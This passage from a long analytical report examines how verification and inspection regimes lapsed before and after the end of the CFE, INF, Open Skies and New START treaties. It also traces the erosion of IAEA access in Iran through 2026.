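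This was largely correct as a description of the ceilings. Simonet, who worked on the treaty for the French delegation in Vienna from 2008, agrees that NATO's 2004 enlargement made the treaty's rationale obsolete, because there were no longer two groups to balance. The confused legal position made the military danger look greater than it was, since most NATO armies had been shrinking for years. But Russia could reasonably object to a rule that still counted Polish tanks in the group meant to balance NATO, even though Poland had joined the alliance.

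Yet the data exchanges and inspections didn't depend on the blocs. An inspector counting tanks at a base near Smolensk learned the same thing whichever alliance Poland belonged to. Russia's argument applied to the limits, but its ministry also announced a halt to information and inspections.

### The replacement that never took effect

The parties had already agreed how to bring the limits up to date. In 1996 they redrew the flank zones, and in November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, they signed an adapted treaty. It would have replaced the bloc ceilings with separate ones for each country and territory. Other European states could have joined, which would have answered the complaint about the Baltic states. The treaty would also have barred countries from stationing weapons in another country without the host's consent or a Security Council resolution.

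Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it, although Ukraine never formally deposited its ratification. The NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. Russia called this a "far-fetched" pretext, arguing that the promises were political and not part of the treaty. It had removed some munitions from Moldova, and in 2006 it signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia. The remaining dispute was over breakaway regions in both countries.

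Neither side looks very good here. The allies had a principled objection, because Russian troops were in Moldova without the host-country consent that the adapted treaty was supposed to guarantee. But by refusing to ratify that treaty, they kept in force a text that both sides knew was out of date and gave Russia its best argument for ceasing to implement it. Russia could have removed the obstacle by withdrawing a fairly small force.

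At a special conference in June 2007, Russia presented six demands, including lower totals for NATO and at least temporary application of the adapted treaty. None won full support. The allies worked out a package that would have linked ratification to progress in Georgia and Moldova, but they put it to Russia only after Putin had signed the suspension decree in July. Russia had tried to amend the agreement before it stopped carrying it out, but it left only about a month between its demands and the decree. Hollis (2007) notes in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* that some observers suspected another motive, anger at American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic.

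### Suspension without a clause

Article XIX of the treaty was the usual "supreme interests" withdrawal clause, with 150 days' notice, and did not mention suspension. Russia still gave 150 days' notice that it would suspend the treaty, and stopped carrying out its obligations on 12 December 2007.

The United States, Turkey, Canada and the Czech Republic objected that the treaty had no provision for suspension, and Britain reserved the right to treat a suspension as a material breach. Their notes are in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, which the Netherlands keeps as the treaty's depositary. Russia answered in July 2008 that its right to withdraw from the treaty included the lesser right to suspend it.

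Hollis thinks it is uncertain whether a right to withdraw from a treaty implies a right to suspend it. Suspension does less harm to a treaty than withdrawal, which favours Russia's reading that it does. But the Vienna Convention deals with the two in separate articles and does not suggest that one right implies the other. Hollis also offers a more mundane reason for Russia's choice, which is that Russian law let the president suspend a treaty urgently on his own authority, but he needed parliament to end one.

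There is also a practical objection to the Russian argument. Suspension was in some ways more comfortable for Russia than withdrawal, because a state that withdraws loses its benefits under the treaty along with its obligations. After December 2007 Russia sent only overall totals, as a gesture of goodwill, and neither hosted nor carried out inspections. But it kept its seat on the treaty's consultative group, and the NATO countries went on sending it their detailed data for almost four years.

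In November 2011, after talks on reviving the adapted treaty had failed, the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia data and stopped accepting its inspectors. They kept to the numerical limits and continued to exchange information with the other parties. Russia left the consultative group in March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea.

### The withdrawal and NATO's suspension in 2023

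Russia had been ignoring the treaty for more than fifteen years when it withdrew. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023) quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, who told a parliamentary newspaper on 15 May 2023 that the old treaty had "long ceased to correspond to reality". Russia gave notice on 9 June and left on 7 November. It repeated its complaints of 2007 and added that Finland's entry into NATO was the "last straw".

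Finland's NATO membership did affect the military balance in the north, because Finland has a long border with Russia and had never joined the CFE Treaty. But Finland applied to join NATO because Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia could not have invoked this change under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because its own breach of an obligation had caused it, but it used the CFE Treaty's withdrawal clause instead.

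On the day Russia left, NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it "for as long as necessary". *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (Sullivan, 2023) gave the American legal ground as a fundamental change of circumstances. Governments seldom base an arms-control decision on this ground, which is set out in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and others also suspended the treaty.

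Italy and the United States could easily show that Russian participation had been an essential basis of their consent. No NATO government would have capped its tanks in 1990 if Moscow had been free to build as many as it liked. It was harder to show that the change had been unforeseen, because the treaty had a withdrawal clause and the negotiators had plainly considered that a party might leave. The two governments therefore relied on the combination of Russia's withdrawal and its invasion of another party, which they said nobody had foreseen. But they also described the invasion as exactly the kind of war that the treaty was designed to prevent, which, if true, means the negotiators had at least considered such a war.

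Speaking for Russia, Zhdanova (2023) told a security forum in Vienna, in *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*, that by suspending the treaty, the allies had indirectly admitted that Russia was entitled to do so in 2007. That doesn't follow for the countries that relied on Article 62, which expressly allows suspension where it would allow withdrawal. Russia, by contrast, had relied on the treaty's own withdrawal clause. The claim is harder to dismiss for Germany, which cited extraordinary events affecting its supreme interests and gave 150 days' notice, much as Russia had done in 2007.

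Zhdanova also accused the allies, with some justification, of ignoring the proper procedure. Portugal gave the three months' notice that the Vienna Convention usually requires, invited objections and recorded that it had received none, but the United States gave only thirty days' notice. Bulgaria, citing special urgency, gave one day, and Poland notified the depositary in June 2024, twelve days after its suspension had taken effect.

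The allies chose to suspend the treaty so that they could return to it later, but they made their return conditional on Russia's return or the end of the war. *The CFE Treaty’s Demise and the OSCE*, published by Just Security, therefore describes the option as largely theoretical. Kazakhstan also suspended the treaty in December 2025. Of the 29 countries still formally in it, only Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine have not filed a suspension, and Ukraine stopped implementing it when Russia invaded.

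The allies lost little information about Russia in 2023, because Russia had withheld it since 2007. They did give up information about Belarus, from which Russian troops had marched on Kyiv. A week before NATO's announcement, Belarus suspended the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic but promised to keep applying it towards all other parties. The other allies' suspensions covered Belarus as well, and in June 2024 Belarus suspended the whole treaty.

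### Missile inspections that expired in 2001

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. The two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 of them by 1991. Inspectors counted missiles at bases and watched crews crush, burn or blow them up. They also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one factory in each country.

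The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired after thirteen years, on 31 May 2001. The negotiators reasoned that once the missiles and their launchers were gone, inspectors would have nothing left to count, and any such missile that a satellite spotted later would itself be a violation.

The plan worked less well for a new cruise missile, which is small and can look much like a permitted one. Its range depends on its fuel and engine, which a satellite can't photograph.

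In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the charge in November 2018. The treaty allowed tests of a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to Coats, Russia had tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a truck. He argued that the tests together gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

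Russia at first denied knowing which missile the Americans meant. After the Americans named it, Russia acknowledged that it existed but said it could fly no further than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign military attachés near Moscow. The United States and most of its allies stayed away, arguing correctly that a static display could not show the missile's range. But the United States would not publish the intelligence behind its own account, so outsiders had to decide which government to believe.

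The stronger evidence supports the American charge. NATO's members jointly endorsed it in December 2018, even though several, including Germany, badly wanted to save the treaty. The Dutch government said that its own intelligence services had confirmed the violation. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia, but wreckage and a flight path are easier to check than a secret test.

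Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. Its most serious charge concerned an American missile-defence site in Romania, whose launchers resembled those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. American officials replied that the site lacked the equipment and software to launch Tomahawks. They were probably right about the site as it stood, but software is another thing satellites can't detect. In August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a launcher of that type on land. Russia also objected to American target missiles and armed drones. These objections were weaker, because the treaty permitted certain missiles for testing defences, and drones, unlike cruise missiles, are designed to return.

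Permanent inspections might not have settled all this. The old rules covered listed sites and missile types, and an inspector looking at a canister would still have had to work out the missile's range. But the two governments would have had officers with a right of entry and a routine for negotiating new tests. Instead they had a commission that met in 2016 and 2017 without result.

### Russian breach and Chinese missiles

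When President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he complained about Russian cheating and about China, which was free to build the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. These are separate grounds for leaving that need different evidence.

The argument about China had strong factual support. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party. Such missiles could hit American bases in Japan and Guam. The treaty barred the United States from putting equivalent missiles on land. It could respond from ships and aircraft, but those cost more.

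But the United States and the Soviet Union knew in 1987 that their treaty did not bind China, which already had missiles of this kind, though far fewer. Russia also raised the problem in October 2007, when Putin told visiting American ministers that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty unless other countries joined. That month the United States and Russia invited all states to join, but none of the countries with such missiles agreed. China had little reason to, since it would have given up most of its missile force while the United States and Russia gave up nothing new.

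Some supporters of withdrawal had made up their minds before anyone publicly accused Russia. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2011 that the United States should either expand the treaty's membership or end it.

The formal US case for leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty rested only on Russia's conduct. On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it sixty days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice under the withdrawal clause. Russia also suspended its obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

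If Pompeo's offer was sincere, Russia could have kept the United States in the treaty by destroying the 9M729, whatever China did. The breach was therefore a reason to demand compliance. American officials also argued that the treaty did not limit Chinese missiles. Russia could not change that, so it was a reason to leave even if Russia complied. American officials used the argument about China again when New START was running out.

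### Russia's moratorium, 2019–2025

After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO put little trust in this promise because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In December 2021 Russia proposed instead that neither it nor the United States place such missiles where they could reach the other's territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

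By then both sides had become more interested in inspections. In October 2020 Putin suggested letting Russians visit the American missile-defence sites in Europe and letting NATO check Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, for the 9M729. In early 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss letting Russia confirm that the American sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawks, in exchange for similar access to two Russian bases. It made the offer in a confidential reply to Russia, which a Spanish newspaper published. Either visit might have helped settle accusations that the governments had traded for years.

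On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium "have ceased to exist" and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. The ministry cited American plans to station Typhon and Dark Eagle missiles in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025).

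The American plans were real and public. But under the moratorium's original terms, an American deployment in one region would have released Russia only in that region, and the American missiles were not yet in Germany. Russia had also fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Because the moratorium was a unilateral promise, Russia did not have to give notice before ending it. The moratorium also had no verification that could end with it.

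### Open Skies and the better satellite

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the Americans and Soviets photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union refused. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and the resulting treaty took effect in 2002 with North American, European and former Soviet members. Members had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020.

The visiting and host countries carried out each Open Skies flight together. The visiting country gave 72 hours' notice of its arrival and then submitted a route, which the host could challenge on safety grounds but not to hide a base. Officers from the host country flew on the aircraft and could examine its cameras beforehand. The rules limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Both countries kept the pictures, and any other member could buy a copy.

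On 21 May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Russia of restricting flights in three main ways. Since 2014 Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, where it keeps a large force, to 500 kilometres. It kept flights 10 kilometres away from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. In September 2019 it had refused part of a flight over a major military exercise. Pompeo also suspected that Russia was using pictures from its own flights to choose missile targets in the United States and Europe.

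Russia's justifications for its restrictions varied in quality. It blamed the Kaliningrad limit on a Polish flight that had crossed the small territory back and forth and disrupted air traffic. The treaty forbade flights within 10 kilometres of a non-member's border, but this rule applied only if the two regions were independent countries, as Russia and very few other countries maintain. The 2019 refusal was the hardest to defend, because large exercises are exactly what other countries want to observe. The United States had retaliated by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii. Despite Russia's restrictions, most of its territory remained open to observation flights.

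American critics of the treaty also argued that the United States would have had little need for the flights even if Russia had complied perfectly. US satellites took sharper pictures, on more days, and needed no other country's permission. The two American observation aircraft dated from the 1960s and kept breaking down, and replacing them would cost about $250 million. Russia had fewer good satellites, so it learned more from the flights than the United States did. Allies who wanted pictures could buy them from commercial satellite companies.

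This was a good argument for the United States alone, but most of the other members had no reconnaissance satellites. The day after the announcement, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and several other European countries said that they shared the concerns about Russia but found the treaty useful and would stay in it. Unlike a satellite, an aircraft can fly beneath cloud and doesn't follow a predictable orbit. More important, a small country could plan a flight itself and show the pictures to anyone. Russia could hardly call the pictures fakes, because Russian officers had been on board. The allies saw an American satellite photograph only if Washington chose to release it, and after Iraq not everyone would take Washington's word.

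Commercial satellites have since weakened this reply but not removed it, because a country that relies on foreign satellites may lose access to their images when it disagrees with the country that supplies them. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers around the world printed commercial images of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine. These images showed much of what an Open Skies flight would have shown. But the most useful ones came from American companies, and in March 2025, during a dispute about peace talks, the United States briefly cut Ukraine off from a government service that supplied such images.

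Open Skies required a state to give six months' notice before withdrawing but, unlike most arms-control treaties, did not require it to cite extraordinary events as the reason. The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

Russia could no longer photograph the United States, but American allies could still fly over Russia and might pass on what they saw. Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing not to do so and to let it photograph American bases in Europe. It did not get the assurances it wanted. In January 2021 it announced that it would prepare to leave, though it waited to see whether the new American president, Joe Biden, would rejoin. Biden's administration told Moscow in May that it would not, and Russia left on 18 December 2021. It invaded Ukraine about two months later. The remaining members can still fly over each other, but most of them are friendly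 with one another.

### Did monitoring fail before the claim of obsolescence?

Russia declared the CFE Treaty's limits outdated while inspectors were still visiting its bases in 2007, and it then stopped the inspections on those grounds. Both sides had good information about each other's forces, so the other parties could judge Russia's claim, and many accepted that it was partly true. The disagreement was about Georgia, Moldova and the terms of a replacement.

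The INF inspections ended in 2001, when no one was calling the treaty obsolete. That was thirteen years before the United States publicly accused Russia of cheating and seventeen before Trump cited China as a reason to leave. Without inspectors, the parties could not resolve the cheating charge, and the unresolved charge gave officials who wanted to leave because of China a legal ground for doing so. Working inspections would have done nothing about Chinese missiles, but they might have forced those officials to argue for leaving on the basis of China alone.

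With Open Skies, Russia's restrictions came first, then the claim that the treaty was obsolete, and then the end of the flights. Russia helped make the treaty look redundant, because each refusal made the flights less useful. But the argument that satellites could replace the flights didn't depend on these refusals. The United States could have made it in 2002, when the treaty took effect and American satellites were already better than the permitted cameras.

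## New START: from paused inspections to expiry, 2020–2026

New START outlasted the other arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow, but its inspections stopped in March 2020, almost six years before it expired. Russia claimed in 2023 that circumstances had changed, and the United States argued in 2026 that the limits were out of date, both years after the two countries had last inspected each other's missile bases.

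### Counting warheads

New START allowed each side eighteen inspections a year. The most valuable were at missile bases, where inspectors could check compliance with the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads. The host first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile. The host's crew opened that missile's nose cone and covered the contents, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Because the host did not know in advance which missile they would choose, giving a false figure for any missile risked detection.

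New START allowed the United States and Russia 36 inspections a year between them, or 324 in the nine years after it took effect in February 2011. They made 328 before the pandemic, so they used practically every one, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They also exchanged recordings of the signals from some missile tests, and their consultative commission met nineteen times, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*.

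### From a pause to a refusal

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years with inspections still on hold. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it gave notice of an inspection. Within a day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection.

Russia said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. If that was true, the complaint was fair, because Russia had agreed to mutual inspections. The State Department answered that nothing was stopping Russian inspectors from travelling. It added that the treaty's exemption clause was meant for problems at particular sites, and that Russia had named none.

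The commission could have dealt with a dispute about visas and flights. It was due to meet that November, but four days before the session Russia postponed it, blaming the state of relations with Washington, and then refused to set a new date. Travel therefore seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to convene the commission, but it did not accuse Russia of exceeding the limits. In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the cap, but no inspector ever checked that number.

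### Suspension and countermeasures in 2023

President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation. His best argument was about security. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian strategic bomber base in December 2022, with Western help according to Putin, and Washington was now asking to inspect such bases. A government at war has reason to worry about what inspectors might pass on to its enemy. But this was a reason to negotiate special arrangements for the bomber bases, and Russia had also closed its missile and submarine bases to inspectors.

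Johnson points out in *Sealing Pandora's Box* that Article XIV of the treaty let a party withdraw but did not provide for suspension. Russia therefore relied on the general law of treaties, claiming a material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances.

The alleged breach mainly concerned submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers that the United States had stopped counting after converting them so that they could no longer fire or carry nuclear weapons. Russia had complained since 2018 that it could not confirm the conversions were irreversible. This was a real technical dispute, but Russia was refusing to attend the commission that handled such disputes.

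Russia argued that circumstances had changed because the United States now sought its "strategic defeat". It said this contradicted the principles in the treaty's preamble, without which it would not have signed. American policy had become more hostile, but mainly because Russia invaded Ukraine, so the argument fails under Article 62. Hostility is a poor reason to stop checking a rival's nuclear weapons, since friendly states have much less need to check. Russia also failed to give the usual three months' notice.

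The United States maintained that the treaty still bound Russia. It took countermeasures, which it described as proportionate and reversible, rather than suspending the treaty as it had the INF Treaty in 2019. In March 2023 it withheld its twice-yearly data. In May it voluntarily published its totals of 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers. In June it stopped its day-to-day notifications.

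The United States aimed to bring Russia back into compliance by denying it the benefits of a treaty it was not carrying out, but Russia did not return. The treaty remained legally in force, but from then on neither government used its inspections or detailed data exchanges. That left Russia's promise to respect the caps, the American position that both sides were still bound by them, and advance notice of missile launches.

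### The offer of one more year

New START did not allow a second extension, so it was bound to expire on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea" but had not formally replied when the treaty was about to expire, according to The Irish Times' *A world without nuclear arms control begins today*.

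Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators in 2010, thought accepting a one-year extension was a "no-brainer". She argued that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. In The Independent's *The last US-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire*, she also said that the extension would not interfere with American preparations for a larger Chinese force. This seems right for most of those preparations, because new submarines, missiles and bombers take many years to build and New START permitted modernisation. The limits mainly prevented the United States from putting stored warheads back on existing missiles.

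Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, saw a different weakness in the offer. He told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that it would mean little unless Russia also resumed verification, which Putin had not proposed. Without verification, the United States would have had to rely on Russia's promise about warheads it could not count.

Trump turned the offer down on the day the treaty expired. He called New START a "badly negotiated deal" and said he wanted a new treaty, which Nanias, in *Šen-čen*, words as "improved and modernised". He needed no legal ground to refuse the offer because the treaty was expiring anyway.

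### A treaty without China

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the full American case in Geneva on 6 February. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he argued the 2010 limits were no longer relevant in 2026, for three main reasons. China was expanding its nuclear forces at a pace not seen in over half a century. Russia was building weapons the treaty did not cover, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo. Russia also had thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty had never limited.

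The point about China is the strongest of these. The United States accepted 1,550 warheads as enough to deter Russia when China's arsenal was small. If the United States must soon deter two large nuclear powers at once, the same cap restricts it more. Much of China's buildup also came after the United States last consented to the treaty, by extending it in February 2021. That summer, independent researchers found the first of three large fields of new missile silos in western China.

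DiNanno overstated China's arsenal, however, when he said it was close to the treaty's warhead numbers. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads in total. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that only 34 were deployed in January 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. DiNanno expected China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. That expected growth is a good reason to want different limits for the 2030s, but a weaker reason to refuse to keep the existing limits for one more year.

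His other two points concern gaps that were in the treaty from the start or that the United States knew about when it extended the treaty. The negotiators left out shorter-range weapons in 2010. Putin had presented the cruise missile and the torpedo in 2018, three years before the extension. The treaty also let either party raise new kinds of strategic weapons in the commission, although Russia would not meet there after 2022.

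China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* explains that Chinese officials say the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce first. Those two countries hold about 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. A treaty that froze all three arsenals would make China's inferiority permanent, and one with equal ceilings would permit China to keep building. It is therefore unclear what the United States could offer China in return for signing. But China's argument weakens as it builds more silos, and it does not explain why China will not at least share information.

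New START's cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers might suit the United States, Russia and China. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis has calculated that China would probably stay under the cap even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that all three countries voluntarily promise to respect the cap, but warns that this arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

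Russia also has its own view of who is missing from arms-control talks. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in October 2026 that future talks could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Both arsenals are smaller than China's, and Britain and France have been as reluctant as China to negotiate over their weapons. If every nuclear power must join before any accepts limits, there will probably be no limits for a long time.

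### Inspections without limits

The American objection to the caps does not apply to the inspections, because inspecting a Russian missile is just as useful to the United States whatever China builds. Albertson (2026) draws this conclusion in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He proposes a new legally binding treaty between the United States and Russia that would focus on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits.

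Podvig had said something similar a month earlier. He thought New START's value lay in its inspections, data exchanges and notifications, and that higher ceilings would be worth accepting to get them back. Without such information, each side has to plan for the worst case and may build weapons to match ones that do not exist.

Such a treaty could work technically. Each government would declare what it had, and inspectors would check the declaration, whether the total was 1,500 or 3,000. A false declaration would still be a violation.

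Getting Russia to agree would be difficult. It stopped inspections in 2022 and 2023 because of the war and its relations with Washington, not because of the size of the caps. In 2025 it offered limits without inspections, the opposite of Albertson's plan. Under the Vienna Document, European states already share military information without limiting their forces, but Russia refused to take part in the annual data exchange in 2023. Limits also gave each side something in return for letting foreign officers into its bases, and without limits, military leaders could reasonably ask what their country gains from inspections.

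Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, thinks Russian cheating had made the treaty ineffective long before it expired. *The INF Treaty and New START* (Schneider, 2026) cites a 2026 State Department finding that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's main limits more than once in recent years. Schneider adds that Russia could have loaded many more warheads onto its missiles since inspections ended, and might have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western estimates indicate.

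The State Department's finding should be taken seriously, though a year earlier the department had said only that Russia might have been over the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Schneider's larger figure is possible but has not been observed, and nobody outside Russia can rule it out because nobody has inspected a Russian missile since March 2020. His evidence is a good reason not to trust an unverified Russian promise like the one Putin offered, but it makes inspections more valuable.

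### From expiry to December 2026

Outsiders detected no immediate build-up after the treaty expired. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake agreement that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In February 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. In June, Schneider thought the United States still appeared to be observing them.

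SIPRI estimates that in January 2026, just before New START expired, Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads, up from 1,718 a year earlier, and the United States had about 1,770. Both figures are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they do not show that either country broke it, because SIPRI includes weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The United States declared 1,419 warheads in 2023, several hundred fewer than SIPRI estimated, largely because of this difference in counting. According to Kurir's *NUKLEARNO ORUŽJE JE RASPOREĐENO!*, SIPRI attributes much of the latest worldwide rise in deployed warheads to new estimates of Russian forces and new information about China and India.

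Talks on a replacement had not begun by late November. In June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told a Moscow conference that he saw some signs of American interest but no dialogue (Rossiyskaya Gazeta 2026). In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (Kommersant 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). By the end of September Peskov was saying that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

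Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and made no commitments on arms, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to speak of formal talks, with the United States alone or with China included, Kommersant reported. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the discussion but that no three-way consultations were planned, according to the Russian news site Life.ru.

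Under an older agreement, the two countries still warn each other before launching long-range missiles, and they still run the round-the-clock centres that pass on these messages. They can still use satellites to observe silos, submarines in port and bombers parked in the open, but New START's ban on interfering with those satellites or hiding weapons from them has lapsed. For almost everything else, each government depends on its own intelligence. Researchers outside government have lost the official figures they used to check their estimates.

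Neither side can count the warheads on the other's missiles. American inspectors last did so more than six and a half years ago, and Russia's last declaration is over four years old. If the two governments agreed to resume inspections, Russia would first have to make a new declaration. Inspectors could check whether it was accurate on the day they arrived, but probably not whether Russia had kept to the limits since the last inspections.

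## Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, 2018–2026

Iran is still a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT), and its basic inspection agreement is still in force. Yet by November 2026 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had access to only one nuclear site in Iran, the Bushehr power station. Iran had reduced their access after the United States abandoned a nuclear deal and restored sanctions. The inspectors lost most of their remaining access after Israel and the United States bombed sites under inspection.

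### The layers of inspection

Iran's oldest verification commitment is its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in 1974. The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to have one. Iran must declare its nuclear material and facilities, keep accounts of the material and let inspectors check the accounts on site. It has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA's 27 February 2026 report to its Board of Governors. A supplementary rule, modified Code 3.1, requires Iran to submit the design of a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. The original rule let it wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

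This layer works well for material that a government has declared and much less well for anything it has hidden. The second layer, the Additional Protocol, helps with hidden activities by giving the IAEA more information, for example about uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and by letting inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and again from January 2016.

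The third layer came from the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to cap enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, at 3.67 per cent and to limit how much enriched uranium it kept. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. Inspectors could enter the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day. They could also monitor the production of centrifuge parts for twenty years and of uranium ore for twenty-five.

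American officials judged these limits by breakout time, which is how long a party that stops complying would need to acquire what the agreement was meant to deny it. In Iran's case, this meant enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

Monitoring the centrifuge workshops mattered because centrifuges are fairly small and easy to move. Unless inspectors count the machines as Iran makes them, they cannot be sure that all of them are in the declared plants.

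### From the American withdrawal to the end of the extra checks

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that it did not limit Iran's missiles and that its main nuclear limits would expire, most of them after ten or fifteen years. The expiry dates were a weakness, but the United States had accepted them in 2015 and the important ones were still years away. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Because the deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, Trump did not have to give notice or cite extraordinary events.

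Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps. It relied on a passage in the deal that allowed it to stop meeting some or all of its commitments if sanctions returned. At first it did not restrict inspections.

After assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to cut back inspections unless Iran got sanctions relief. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and the nuclear deal's extra checks. It had a good case for ending the protocol, which it had never ratified, and the extra checks, which belonged to a deal the United States had already left. Its case on Code 3.1 was weak, because Iran had accepted the rule in 2003 and its safeguards agreement allows changes to such rules only by agreement with the IAEA.

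Some cameras continued recording in the centrifuge workshops, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised it, Iran removed the cameras. By then it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In early 2023 an American defence official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about twelve days.

| Layer | What it let inspectors check | What happened to it |
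|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement | Declared material and facilities | In force, but Iran has refused access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and inspectors have visited only Bushehr since 28 February 2026 |
| Modified Code 3.1 | Designs of new facilities, early | Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 |
| Additional Protocol | Undeclared places and a wider range of activities | Iran applied it in 2003–2006 and 2016–2021 |
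| Extra checks under the 2015 deal | Centrifuge production, uranium ore, daily enrichment | Iran ended access in February 2021 and removed the cameras in June 2022 |

### The attacks of June 2025 and the Cairo agreement

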